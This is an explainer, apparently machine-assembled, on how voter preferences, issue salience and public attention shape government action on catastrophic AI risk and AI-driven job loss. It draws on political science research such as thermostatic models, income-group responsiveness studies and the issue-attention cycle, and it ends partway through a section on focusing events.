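# Voter pressure, public attention and government action on AI risk and job loss

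## What would it mean for voters to drive AI policy?

Governments make policy on artificial intelligence (AI) when they pass laws about it, set up agencies to test it, pay to retrain workers, or decide to leave its developers alone. Two-thirds of Americans favour more regulation of AI, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But hardly anyone votes on it. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan put AI at 1% of what drove people's votes in the US midterm elections of November 2026. So when a government acts on AI, the pressure may have come from voters, but it may also have come from worried officials, scientists, AI companies or organised campaigners.

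Much of the debate concerns two harms. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, causes mass harm because people misuse it or lose control of it. Job displacement is the loss of jobs or hiring because machines or software do the work. Eight in ten American adults want their government to prioritise keeping AI under human control and protecting workers, according to a poll of 2,140 people reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). But people experience the two harms very differently. A laid-off worker knows that she has lost her job, even if she cannot tell whether software or a weak economy was the cause. A graduate whom nobody hires has even less evidence of the cause. Job losses also fall on particular people in particular occupations and towns, who can share their experiences and complain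 to the same representative. A catastrophe could hit almost anyone, so there is no obvious group of victims to organise. Until one happens, most voters know of the risk only through warnings, test results and news of smaller incidents.

### Wanting something and caring about it

A preference is what a person wants government to do about an issue. Salience is how much the issue matters to them when they think about politics or decide how to vote. Someone can tell pollsters that they favour strict rules on AI but never think about the issue otherwise.

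How much voters seem to care about AI depends heavily on how pollsters ask. A prompted question names the issue and asks for a view on it. When Navigator Research asked one, 66% wanted more regulation. In the same survey, respondents also picked from a list the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, and 21% chose AI, against 61% for inflation and the cost of living. The most-important-problem question offers no list. Gallup (2026) telephoned 1,200 adults in July and asked "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The share whose answers fell in the nearest category to AI, "Advancement of computers/technology", rounded to zero. In the first seven months of 2026, that share reached 1% only in April. Some worry about AI may be counted in other categories, since a person who fears that software will take her job might well answer "unemployment"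 or "the economy", but unemployment got only 1% in July.

Part of that drop comes from the question format alone. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll taken after the 2008 presidential election that asked people which one issue had mattered most to their vote. When pollsters read a list of five issues that included the economy, 58% chose the economy; without a list, 35% named it. Only 8% of people who heard the list named an issue that wasn't on it, compared with 43% of those who didn't hear it. Question order also matters, because respondents who have just answered several questions on a topic are much more likely to bring it up when an open question follows.

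Support for a policy in surveys can also fall when the question includes tradeoffs. In *Under what conditions can public opinion affect policy-making*, Garritzmann, Busemeyer and Neimanns surveyed eight European countries about education, which nearly everybody likes. Support for higher spending was 72% when the question included no tradeoff, 48% when higher taxes would pay for it, and 25% when the money would come from other parts of the welfare state. A question about AI rules that leaves out delayed products or higher prices may overstate support in the same way.

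It would be convenient if the open question simply measured salience. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argued that it mixes up two things, how important an issue is to someone and how much of a problem it is at the moment. He started from a standard model of voting, in which a voter judges a politician by the distance between what she wants and what the politician offers on each issue, multiplied by a weight for that issue. The weights add up to one, and they are the importance. The distance is the problem. Her "most important problem" is then whichever issue has the largest product of the two:

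most important problem = the issue *j* with the largest value of (weight *b<sub>j</sub>* × distance *d<sub>j</sub>*)

Suppose a voter gives AI a weight of 0.3 and inflation a weight of 0.2, and that AI policy is 2 units from what she wants while inflation is 5 units away. Multiplying weight by distance gives AI a score of 0.6 and inflation a score of 1.0, so she tells the pollster "inflation", even though she gives AI more weight. If prices then settle and the inflation gap shrinks to 1 unit, she will answer "AI" the next time, though she cares about it no more than before. Wlezien found shifts of this kind in Gallup's American data for 1973 to 2000, where mentions of the economy rose when the economy weakened.

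Nobody has fully solved this problem. *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) compared answers about the most important "problem" with answers about the most important "issue" and found them strikingly similar. *Measuring issue salience in British elections* (Johns, 2010) used data from the 2005 British election to suggest that people may name whatever tops the campaign agenda instead of what matters most to them. Asking voters directly how important an issue is to them does not obviously help either. *New Measures of Issue Salience* (Niemi and Bartels, 1985) tested such questions from American election surveys of 1979 and 1980 and found that the issues people called important weighed no more in their vote choices than other issues did. A low number on an open question, like Buchanan's 1%, is therefore good evidence that AI is not at the front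 of people's minds, but weaker evidence of how they would vote if a candidate made it an issue. Changes over time on one identically worded question are probably safer to interpret than the level on any single question. On Navigator Research's list, AI had been at 7% as recently as December 2025.

### How voters could reach policy

Voters can change policy most directly by replacing the people who make it. They elect a candidate who wants AI rules instead of one who does not, and the new official votes according to the views she already held.

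Voters can also influence an official who keeps her seat. If she expects to lose votes over AI at the next election, she may change her position well before it. *Dynamic Representation* (Stimson, Mackuen and Erikson, 1995) named replacing officials and this "rational anticipation" as the two mechanisms by which American policy responds to public opinion. Anticipation is hard to study because an official who changes position in time avoids losing those votes, so the effect doesn't show in the election results. It also depends on what officials believe voters will care about, and they can guess wrong. Buchanan's 1% figure therefore does not rule it out.

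Voters can also influence policy through attention. Officials only have time to deal seriously with some issues at once, and those issues make up the agenda. Public interest can push an issue onto the agenda even if few people would switch their vote over it. The political scientists Alexander Kustov and James Dennison pointed out in an explainer for Good Authority (2024) that people who care a lot about an issue also write to officials and join protests, so their concern can shape policy without changing many votes.

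In the education study, Garritzmann and his colleagues found that public opinion had most influence when an issue was salient and people agreed on the direction of reform. When an issue was salient but opinion was split, the public could get it onto the agenda, but the governing parties chose the policy. AI looks like a mixture of these cases. Americans broadly agree on "more regulation", but when Navigator Research let them pick three regulators they would trust, no option reached half: 48% chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% the AI companies. The public can therefore demand regulation while leaving nearly all of its content to others.

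### What an issue is worth in votes

A politician might ignore an 80% majority if few people choose a candidate based on that issue. Suppose that in a district of 100,000 voters, 80% want AI rules and 20% do not, and 1% of each side votes based on the issue. A candidate who backs the rules wins 800 votes and loses 200, for a net gain of 600. Now suppose a more divisive issue splits the district 55 to 45, but 20% of each side votes based on it. Siding with the majority wins 11,000 votes and loses 9,000, for a net gain of 2,000, more than three times as many.

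| Issue | Split | Who votes on it | Votes won | Votes lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI rules | 80–20 | 1% of each side | 800 | 200 | +600 |
| Divisive issue | 55–45 | 20% of each side | 11,000 | 9,000 | +2,000 |
| AI rules, keener opponents | 80–20 | 1% of supporters, 5% of opponents | 800 | 1,000 | −200 |

Each citizen casts a single vote on all the issues together, which further weakens voter pressure on AI. A candidate who takes the popular side on AI and the unpopular side on the divisive issue gains 600 votes and loses 2,000, leaving her down 1,400 overall. But because opinion on AI is lopsided, a small increase in salience would add many votes. If just 3.3% of the district voted on AI rules, the rules would be worth the same 2,000 votes as the divisive issue. Even 600 votes are enough to decide a race with a 500-vote margin.

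All of this assumes that both sides care equally, and often they don't. In the table's last row, opponents of AI rules are five times as likely as supporters to vote on the issue, so backing a policy with 80% support loses votes. The threshold is the ratio of supporters to opponents. With an 80–20 split, backing the policy loses votes once opponents are more than four times as likely to vote on the issue; with a 90–10 split, they must be more than nine times as likely.

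Gun control is the usual real example. In a 2011 survey described in Contexts' *The Gun Control Paradox*, 57% of respondents favoured requiring a police permit to buy a gun. Supporters also reported stronger feelings than opponents did. But 13% of opponents had both written to a public official and given money to an organisation over the issue, compared with 3% of supporters. Among 100,000 people, that would be about 5,600 opponents and 1,700 supporters who had done both. Hill (2022) argued that an intense minority shows politicians how strongly it feels through actions that take effort or money, since anybody can tell a pollster that they feel strongly.

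The minority that cares more about an issue can be the one that favors regulation. *The Tyranny of the Single Minded* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2019) describes a committed group of green voters with no equivalent group on the other side, because people who dislike environmental rules tend to dislike taxes and regulation in general. A few thousand people whose vote depends on AI safety could matter more than the millions who agree with them in polls. These calculations also leave out money and lobbying, which a company can use to argue for the policies it wants without having any voters behind it.

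### What counts as government action

"Acting on AI" can mean four different outcomes, which take very different amounts of money and effort. The first is official attention, such as speeches, hearings and introduced bills. The second is a new public body, such as an AI safety institute, which tests and studies advanced AI for a government. The third is a binding law, which goes further because companies must obey it. The fourth is enforcement or funding, such as inspectors, fines, court cases, or a budget for workers who lose their jobs.

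Governments can do any one of these without the others. A minister can found an institute without a new law, and a legislature can pass a law without funding its enforcement. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, the US Senate took up wider background checks on gun buyers. Polls showed that about 90% of Americans supported them, but the proposal failed in April 2013. The public influenced Congress if influence is measured by official attention, but not if it is measured by laws passed.

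### How to tell whether voters were the cause

Suppose a legislature requires safety tests for frontier AI, and 80% of the public approves. Political scientists call this match between policy and majority opinion congruence, whatever caused it. Responsiveness is the stronger claim that a change in public opinion caused a later change in policy.

On an issue like AI, a match between policy and majority opinion is weak evidence that voters drove the policy. If four-fifths of people favour regulation in general, almost any rule will match majority opinion, whoever wrote it and for whatever reason. The bill's sponsor may have listened to a scientist, or a large company may have wanted a rule that it could meet more easily than its rivals. Politicians and journalists may have held the view first and persuaded the public of it, or an accident may have alarmed voters and officials at the same time.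 Voters may also be responsible when a popular bill fails, if those who cared enough to base their vote on it opposed it.

The simplest way to check whether voters drove a law is to look at the timing. If officials drafted the law before the public took any interest, public interest did not start the process, though it may have helped the law pass. Even if public interest came first, that proves little by itself, because something else could have changed public opinion first and policy later.

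Comparing politicians who face an election soon with those who don't gives better evidence, and Bouton and colleagues offer a good model. US senators serve six-year terms, and a third of them face election every two years, so at any time some are much closer to an election than others. Democratic senators became more likely to vote for gun rights as their own elections approached, and Republican senators became more likely to vote for environmental protection. Both groups moved away from their party's line and towards the minority of voters who cared most about the issue. Senators who were retiring or held safe seats did not shift. The retiring senators heard the same news and arguments as their colleagues, so the difference is hard to explain without fear of losing votes. On abortion, where both sides have single-issue voters, the approach of an election made no difference. Few claims about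 voters and AI policy rest on evidence this careful, though the study covers how individual senators voted and not which laws passed.

Many decisions about AI happen once, in one country, with no convenient comparison group, so researchers have to rely on documents and testimony, such as drafts, minutes, internal emails and the accounts of people who were present. Unlike polls, these can show who proposed a measure and what worried them at the time. Such sources should be read with some suspicion, because politicians would usually rather credit the public than a lobbyist, and campaigners like to credit themselves. President Obama, for example, attributed the failure of the background-check proposal to opponents who stayed focused on that one issue at election time. He had wanted the measure to pass, so he had reasons to prefer that explanation, but the senators' voting records make it much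 more believable.

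## How often does policy follow public opinion?

When American opinion on an issue changes a lot and stays changed, policy often moves the same way. But state laws match what most people in the state want only about half the time. Researchers get findings like these by comparing what the public wanted on many issues with what government did. The results give a rough base rate for how often voters get what they tell pollsters they want, but they can't show who was responsible for any one law.

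Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, examined issues on which American public opinion shifted between 1935 and 1979 and asked whether policy shifted in the same direction. It often did, especially when the change in opinion was large and stable and the issue was salient. They concluded that opinion is often a "proximate cause" of policy, and that it affects policy more than policy affects opinion. They also warned against assuming that American government responds to the public everywhere.

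Page and Shapiro considered whether policies came before changes in opinion, but a president who campaigns for a bill can move opinion before there is any policy to measure. In that case, public opinion may be only the proximate cause of the policy. Wikisum's *Page and Shapiro*, a set of notes by graduate students, raises this objection and adds that the same two researchers argued in 1987 that presidents can change public opinion. According to the notes, the study treated an issue as more salient when fewer people answered "don't know". That is a much easier test to pass than whether the issue decides people's votes. Most Americans will give a pollster an opinion on AI, so AI could look salient by this measure even though almost nobody votes on it.

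The method also needs opinion to change, and it usually doesn't. On 58% of the 1,128 American policy questions that pollsters asked more than once, opinion moved by less than 6 percentage points. If 80% of people want AI rules one year and 80% want them the next, there is no shift for policy to follow.

Polls also cover an unusual set of issues, because pollsters mostly ask about things people have heard of. Burstein examined this sampling bias in *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress*. His 2003 review of published research had found that opinion had a substantial effect on policy, that the effect was stronger on salient issues, and that it remained strong after researchers accounted for parties, interest groups and elites. But if salient issues are both easier to study and more likely to show an effect, the average study will overstate how much opinion matters. Suppose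 a legislature deals with 100 issues and pollsters ask about 30 of them. Policy follows opinion on 20 of those 30, and on 20 of the other 70. A researcher who relies on polls will report that policy follows opinion 67% of the time, when the true rate is 40%. The public may have no opinion on some of the issues that pollsters leave out.

### Half of the time in the states

American states are useful for this research because fifty governments face the same questions. In a 2012 study, the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared majority opinion with state policy on 39 questions. *The democratic deficit on salient issues* (Hare and Monogan, 2018) recounts that they found policy matched opinion only half of the time, about what chance would produce on a yes-or-no question. Policy matched opinion more often on salient issues.

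Opinion could still have had an effect. Suppose 60% of people in one state and 80% in another want a rule, and only the second state has it. Higher support goes with adoption, but the majority in the first state still hasn't got what it wants, so a bare majority may not be enough.

Hare and Monogan went back to seven of the questions in 2014, four on immigration and three on health. They asked 1,000 Americans about each and used a statistical model to estimate opinion in each state. Both subjects had become more prominent since 2008. Related stories in the *New York Times* were up 35% for health and 26% for immigration. The mismatch between opinion and policy had shrunk somewhat. States were more likely to move into line with the majority when it was large, even after the researchers accounted for earlier policy. This is encouraging for supporters of AI rules, since a large majority favors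 them. But the study has only two points in time, so it can't show that attention caused the change. These issues also had far more attention than AI has. At their 2014 peaks, 17% of Americans named immigration as the country's most important problem and 16% named health care, while hardly anyone names AI.

How closely policy follows opinion also depends on the kind of issue. Hare and Monogan describe "easy" issues, on which people can form an opinion without much background knowledge. State policy on several of these, such as the death penalty, follows opinion on the specific issue. On universal health insurance, a harder subject, elites' preferences mattered more. AI is probably both easy and hard, since the demand to keep it under human control is easy to understand, but few voters could say what a safety test for a frontier model should contain.

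Toshkov, Mäder and Rasmussen (2018) found a similar pattern in Europe. In *Party Government and Policy Responsiveness*, they took representative national polls on 306 specific issues in Denmark, Germany and the United Kingdom and checked whether policy changed within the next four years. Public support made change more likely and faster, but the effect was fairly small. They did not find that coalition governments followed opinion less closely, although they had expected this because voters struggle to know which party to blame. Opinion also did not necessarily matter less when a change went against the government's own preferences. Public support and government support seemed to be substitutes, so a proposal with little of one could still succeed with enough of the other.

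### Why demand falls after government acts

People often judge policy relative to what they already have. When a pollster asks whether government spends too much, too little or about the right amount on defence, the answer depends partly on current spending. Wlezien built his thermostatic model on this idea in 1995. Someone who wants a room at 20 degrees asks for more heat at 15 degrees and stops asking at 20.

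The model has two parts. The first defines the public's relative preference, meaning how much more or less policy it wants than it has now:

relative preference *R<sub>t</sub>* = ideal level *I<sub>t</sub>* − actual level *P<sub>t</sub>*

The second describes what government does about the gap. In a simple form that leaves out the party in power and everything else that affects policy, it is:

next year's policy *P<sub>t+1</sub>* = *P<sub>t</sub>* + *k* × *R<sub>t</sub>*

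Here *k* is the share of the gap that government closes in a year. Suppose we could score the strictness of AI rules from 0 to 100. If the public wants 60, the actual level is 40, and government closes half the gap each year, then *k* is 0.5.

| Year | Ideal level | Actual level | Relative preference | Change in policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | +20 | +10 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | +10 | +5 |
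| 3 | 60 | 55 | +5 | +2.5 |

By the third year, demand for stricter rules has fallen by three-quarters, although the public's ideal hasn't changed. Demand has fallen because voters are getting what they wanted, but a politician who saw only the polls might think they had lost interest or turned against the rules. If government closed only a tenth of the gap each year, demand would still be at 16.2 in year 3. Continued high demand for regulation can therefore be a sign that government has done little.

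Demand can also rise again. If more capable AI systems led people in year 3 to think the right level was 75, the gap would return to 20 despite two years of new rules. The model doesn't include the causes of changes in the ideal level, which could be news, accidents or politicians' speeches.

The thermostat also helps show whether politicians lead public opinion or follow it. Researchers have found in many policy areas that public demand for more policy falls as policy increases. If politicians simply talked people into supporting whatever they were doing, demand should rise instead. Researchers have also found little evidence that opinion changes because of policy changes that governments are about to make. Voters and officials may still be reacting separately to the same events.

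The pattern doesn't appear in every policy area, and it depends on people noticing what government does. They don't need to know the details of a policy, but they can't compare it with their ideal if they have never heard of it. If a government quietly gave an AI safety institute more staff and better access to models, people polled might go on asking for as much action as before. Voters would then give the government little credit, so it would have less reason to act.

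Relative preferences are also vague, since a majority for "more" AI regulation may want slightly more or vastly more. Wording can even reverse the answer. For example, large majorities of Americans favour spending less on "welfare" but more on "the poor".

### Whose opinion counts?

The thermostatic model treats the public as a single group with one preferred policy. The political scientist Martin Gilens asked whether government responds to some people more than others. He collected polls from 1981 to 2002 on 1,779 proposed policies and estimated support among Americans at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income. He then checked whether each proposal became policy within four years.

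Gilens found that proposals were more likely to be adopted when more people in any income group supported them, and that this link was stronger for the affluent. When he looked only at proposals on which the poor and the affluent differed by more than 10 percentage points, the link almost disappeared for the poor, with a coefficient of 0.02 (zero means no link), compared with 0.46 for the affluent. In 2014 he and Benjamin Page added the positions of organised interest groups to the analysis and concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence". If that is right, a poll showing that 80% of the public wants AI rules is almost no evidence of whether the rules will pass, unless well-off people and organised interests want them too.

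The claim became well known outside political science, and other researchers soon reanalyzed the same data. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the middle-income and affluent groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals, or 89.6%. On the remaining 185, the affluent got their way 98 times (53%) and the middle 87 times (47%), a difference that chance could easily produce.

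A blocked policy counts as a win for its opponents in those totals, and blocking a policy is easier than passing one. Proposals passed 37% of the time when most affluent people favoured them but most middle-income people did not, and 26% of the time when the reverse was true. The affluent seem to have an advantage, but far from complete control. Poor people did somewhat worse than either group, mainly because the other two could block policies that poor people favoured.

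Counting wins has its own weakness, because it treats 51% and 90% support as the same. As Branham and colleagues acknowledge, even when both groups were on the same side, a proposal was about 10 percentage points more likely to pass if the affluent supported it more strongly than the middle did. The tally of 98 to 87 leaves out this difference. That omission partly explains how Page and Wlezien, whose views the University of Michigan's CPS Blog set side by side, reached such different conclusions from the same data.

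When income groups agree, ordinary people can also get the policies they want without having any power. Enns (2015), in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, found that policy ends up about where it would be if officials represented the middle class and ignored the affluent. This congruence does not prove that officials respond to the middle class, which could be getting its way only because affluent people want the same things. If so, it could not count on getting its way on issues where affluent people wanted something else.

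### What the income data can and cannot show

In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness*, Enns (2026) argues that the most striking result came from studying only proposals with a gap in support between the groups. Enns attributes it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each of two sets of data disappears or reverses in the combined data.

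| Policy | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| D | 70% | 50% | 40% |

The affluent favor policies A and B more than the poor do, while the poor favor C and D more than the affluent do. Support among the poor is 20 points higher for B than for A, and the chance of adoption is 10 points higher. The same is true of D compared with C. But when all four policies are combined, support among the poor appears to make no difference, because the chance of adoption is 40% at 30% support, averages 40% at 50% support, and is 40% at 70% support.

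Two accounts of how officials respond to public opinion fit every number in this table. In the first, officials ignore the poor, and every 2 extra points of support among the affluent add 1 point to the chance of adoption. In the second, officials weigh both groups equally, and every 4 extra points of support in either group add 1 point, but policies that the affluent like more also have a 10-point advantage for some other reason, such as help from business lobbies.

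Enns found the same problem in the real data. He created 1,000 artificial datasets in which both groups had equal influence but policies preferred by the affluent had a head start, then analysed them using Gilens's method. The typical coefficient was −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, very close to Gilens's results. When Enns adjusted the real data for the head start, the coefficients were 0.33 and 0.31.

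Enns warned against concluding from those last two numbers that rich and poor have equal influence. In further simulations where only one group mattered, his corrected methods wrongly found influence for both, because the groups' opinions are too similar to separate. Support among the middle and the affluent has a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall exactly together.

In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires…"* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman wondered how much this changes the political conclusion, since policies still pass more often when the affluent like them more than other people do. Enns replied that this might not be an advantage. In 1986, for instance, 17% of affluent people and 6% of poor people supported a $700 million cut to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Most affluent people opposed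 the cut, so a better chance of it passing would not have given them what they wanted. Enns suggested that powerful organised interests, the very rich or politicians themselves might have favoured such policies.

Enns has the stronger argument about method, but Gelman's doubt is reasonable because the head start is real and nobody has explained it. Both agree that the data do not cover the truly rich. A family at the 90th percentile had an income of just over $155,000 in 2022, which two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together. These studies do not measure how much influence the owners of an AI company have.

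Enns also compared the public as a whole, rather than divided by income, with 43 prominent interest groups, and found that policy tended to match the preferences of both. On a common scale, the coefficients were 3.11 for the general public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups. The difference between the public and business groups was not statistically significant. These results are still associations, and Enns did not claim to have found the true model. But they make it hard to argue that public opinion has no influence on policy, or that it is the only influence.

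### Agreement as well as attention

Garritzmann and colleagues argue that for policy to follow public opinion, people must both care about an issue and agree on it, a combination they call "loud politics". When people care but disagree, politics is "loud but noisy", and the governing parties have room to follow their own preferences.

This is one possible reason a campaign that draws wide attention to an issue can still fail to get the policy it wants. Attention may bring in people who disagree, or make existing disagreements more visible. This also explains why a lopsided poll isn't enough to move policy. Garritzmann and colleagues note that most people don't care how universities should run their internal affairs, so even a clear majority view would put little pressure on a minister.

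They go further and call salience a necessary condition for public opinion to matter. Taken literally, this means that opinion has no influence on issues people don't care about. Burstein's review supports the weaker claim that salience strengthens the effect of opinion. If the strict claim is right, the large majorities for AI regulation currently give campaigners no influence over policy, while the weaker claim implies that they give a little. The weaker claim seems safer, because politicians can worry about an issue that might become salient before the next election, and because the strict claim comes from work on education, which most people already regard as important.

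### What this predicts for AI

Voters broadly agree on AI regulation but give it low priority, so, based on this research, public opinion should help it only a little. Many popular proposals will fail or be delayed for years. In the United States, where blocking a law is easier than passing one, the failures may well outnumber the successes. Support from a president, a governing party or a major industry should strongly affect which proposals pass. Experts and organised interests should have the most influence over the details, as they usually do in quiet politics, the policymaking that few voters follow.

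The prediction changes if voters start to care. In nearly all of these studies, the public has the most influence when a large majority agrees and is paying attention. Such a majority could move policy quickly if the attention lasts long enough for a law to pass. But attention could also divide the majority, because people who all want "more regulation" might disagree once they have to choose between particular rules with particular costs. This seems more likely with job displacement than with catastrophic AI risk, because protecting workers raises the question of who should pay.

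Under the thermostatic model, a well-publicised AI law should reduce public demand for further action. This is a risk for campaigners, because voters who know few of the details may be nearly as satisfied by a weak law as by a strong one. If demand stays high after a law passes, either people haven't noticed the law or they want more than it gave them.

These predictions could be wrong. If governments pass strict AI laws while almost nobody names AI as an important problem, voter pressure will be a poor explanation for them, even if the laws are popular. If far more people start to name it, opinion stays united and governments still do nothing, then a vocal majority can achieve less than the studies above suggest.

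## Does public attention last long enough to change policy?

Public opinion has the most influence when people agree on an issue and are paying attention to it. But a law can take years to write and pass, and by then people may have lost interest. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Downs (1972) argued that Americans rarely stay focused on one domestic problem for long, even when it is serious and unsolved. He called this pattern the issue-attention cycle.

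### The five stages

The stages vary in length, but Downs thought they almost always came in the same order:

1. A bad situation exists, and some experts or interest groups may already be alarmed, but most people haven't noticed. Conditions are usually worse at this point than they will be when the public takes an interest.
2. Something dramatic happens and the public becomes alarmed. People are also euphoric, because they assume that the country can fix the problem quickly if it tries hard enough.
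3. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost. It may take a lot of money, and it may also take something away from those who benefit from the way things are. Cars cause smog and traffic jams, for example, but millions of people want to drive them.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened by the subject and avoid thinking about it, and others get bored. By now another problem is usually entering its own second stage.
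5. The problem gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals. Unlike in the first stage, though, there may now be agencies and programmes that government created during the alarm.

Not every problem goes through the cycle. Those that do tend to hurt a minority, usually less than 15% of the population, so most people's own lives don't remind them of the problem. The harm tends to come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. These problems also tend to be unexciting, or to have become so. When American television showed riots in the big cities every night, people took an interest in the causes, and lost it when the riots stopped. Simonpoli (2023), in a study guide to the cycle, quotes Downs's explanation that much of the public consumes news "as a form of entertainment".

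Job displacement by AI fits these conditions fairly well. It has hurt a minority so far, AI companies and their customers benefit, and a firm that quietly hires fewer graduates isn't much of a news story. It would no longer fit them if software displaced workers in most occupations, because most families would then have a daily reminder of the problem. Catastrophic AI risk is harder to classify, since it has no victims yet, and warnings probably get less exciting each time people hear them.

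Public attention may last longer when people know whom to blame. Simonpoli suggests that attention to racism is hard to sustain partly because there is no small group of villains, whereas people worried about climate change can direct their anger at the fossil fuel industry. Only a few companies build frontier AI, so they would be an easy target.

### What a surge of attention leaves behind

Downs relied on his own impressions of American politics. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looked for the cycle in government records. Peters and Hogwood used the official manual of the US government to count every change to federal organisations between March 1933 and July 1982. They found 2,071 changes, each of which was the founding of a new body, the replacement of an old one, or an abolition with no replacement.

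They chose organisations as their measure because founding one takes an explicit decision and often a law, while a budget can grow because more people qualify for a benefit. The measure is flawed because a reorganised office may do what it did before, and an agency can change its policy without changing its structure, as the Army Corps of Engineers did on the environment.

Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In environmental policy, 67% of the changes came in the 1970s, and in defence, 61% came in the 1940s. An even spread over the study's five periods would have put about 20% in each. Changes were most evenly spread in natural resources, where the busiest period had 29%. Agriculture and commerce peaked in the 1930s, welfare and transport in the 1960s, and health and energy in the 1970s.

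Downs claimed that a problem gets more attention after its peak than before. Peters and Hogwood could check this only for areas that peaked in the middle of the period they studied. In five of them (defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transport), activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

That figure needs some caution. Education was busiest in the last period, so there is no "after" to measure unless its peak is dated by new bodies alone. Housing peaked in the 1940s but isn't among the five. The periods also differ in length, because the "1930s" lasted less than seven years and the "1970s" ran until the middle of 1982. Dividing the counts by the number of years gives a less tidy result:

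| Policy area | Peak decade | Changes a year before the peak | Changes a year after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Housing | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Transport | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Activity rose in three of these areas and fell in two. The defence comparison is between the peacetime 1930s and the Cold War, so it provides little evidence about public attention. Overall, there is some evidence that problems keep a higher level of government activity after their peak, but it is fairly limited.

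The paper's argument about timing is more useful. Downs never made clear whether people realise the cost of solving a problem before or after government acts. If they realise it before, public attention may fade without any action being taken. If they realise it afterwards, there is already an agency with staff, a budget and people who depend on it, and it won't "automatically self-destruct" when interest fades. Anyone who wants to abolish it has to overcome opposition from its employees and clients, and nobody has to argue any longer that the problem is government's business.

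Later bursts of activity mostly rebuild what already exists. In commerce, replacements made up 38% of all changes in the 1930s, when the federal government was founding new bodies to fight the Depression, and 76% in the 1940s.

Downs's example of a body that outlived public interest was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government created for President Johnson's "War on Poverty". It was still running in 1972, when poverty was no longer a central issue. Downs thought many of its programmes had worked, but with far less money than it would have taken to reduce poverty decisively. Congress replaced the office with another agency in 1975 and abolished that one in 1981, although Head Start, the office's preschool programme for poor children, outlived both. The AI safety institutes could likewise outlast public attention but have too little money to achieve their aims, or be closed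 a few years later.

Peters and Hogwood used answers to the most-important-problem question from 79 Gallup polls to find the decade in which public concern peaked for each of twelve policy areas. Government activity peaked in the same decade as concern in seven areas, in the following decade in four, and before concern only in welfare. The match is weaker for the creation of new government bodies, which peaked in the same decade as concern in five areas, the decade after in four, and the decade before in three. Decades are a crude unit, since an agency founded in 1961 counts as simultaneous with public alarm in 1969. A match also doesn't show that concern drove government activity, because a war can cause both.

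### Why policy changes suddenly

Peters and Hogwood found that government activity came in bursts, and other researchers have found the same in policy more widely. Baumgartner and Jones's *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* describes long periods of stability broken by dramatic change, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium. For instance, Congress created Medicare in 1965 rather than building it up gradually.

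They explain the pattern with two kinds of feedback. Negative feedback counteracts a change, as in the thermostatic model, where the public asks for less when government does more. With positive feedback, change encourages more change. For example, politicians who sense that people are worried about the cost of prescription drugs talk about it more. This makes people more worried, which gives other politicians a reason to join in. The cycle can go on for some time, and during it a small increase in attention can have a large effect.

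Policy is stable the rest of the time partly because so few people are involved. Cairney (2011) writes in *Punctuated Equilibrium* that decision-makers who focus on one issue have to ignore 99 others. They leave most decisions to small groups of officials and interest groups who know the subject. Baumgartner and Jones call this arrangement a policy monopoly when the group also controls how others understand the problem. Its members can keep outsiders away by presenting the issue as solved, too dull or too technical.

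Outsiders who lose the argument there can take it elsewhere, such as to a court, another legislative committee, a state government or the general public. Political scientists call this venue shopping. If the outsiders change how people see the issue, more participants join and the monopoly can collapse, as happened in the United States with nuclear power, pesticides and tobacco.

A sudden change in policy doesn't prove that voters pushed for it, because the public doesn't always drive such changes. The tobacco settlement cost the American industry hundreds of billions of dollars and ended cigarette advertising on billboards. According to Baumgartner and Jones, it came mostly from new legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted and others copied.

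The political scientist John Kingdon studied why a proposal can go nowhere for years and then pass quickly. He separated policymaking into three streams that usually run independently. The first is the problems people worry about. The second is the solutions specialists have worked out, sometimes long before anyone asks for them. The third is politics, including the public mood and who holds office. A policy window opens when all three come together.

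Public attention alone can get a problem noticed and perhaps build some of the political support for action, but it doesn't produce an agreed solution. *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, an open textbook chapter, gives the example of American immigration, where many people want reform but the debate is so partisan that no proposal is likely to win support from both parties. AI policy could stall in the same way if voters became alarmed while specialists were still arguing about what a safety law should require.

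### Why some disasters lead to laws

A sudden, visible event such as a disaster, which political scientists call a focusing event, can push an issue onto the agenda within days. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of them changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. These events could also lead interest groups to mobilize, with some trying to widen the argument and others trying to contain it.

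But an issue that reaches the agenda may still be far from becoming law. *After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compared oil spills, nuclear accidents, earthquakes and hurricanes, and found that the politics that followed varied with the type of disaster.

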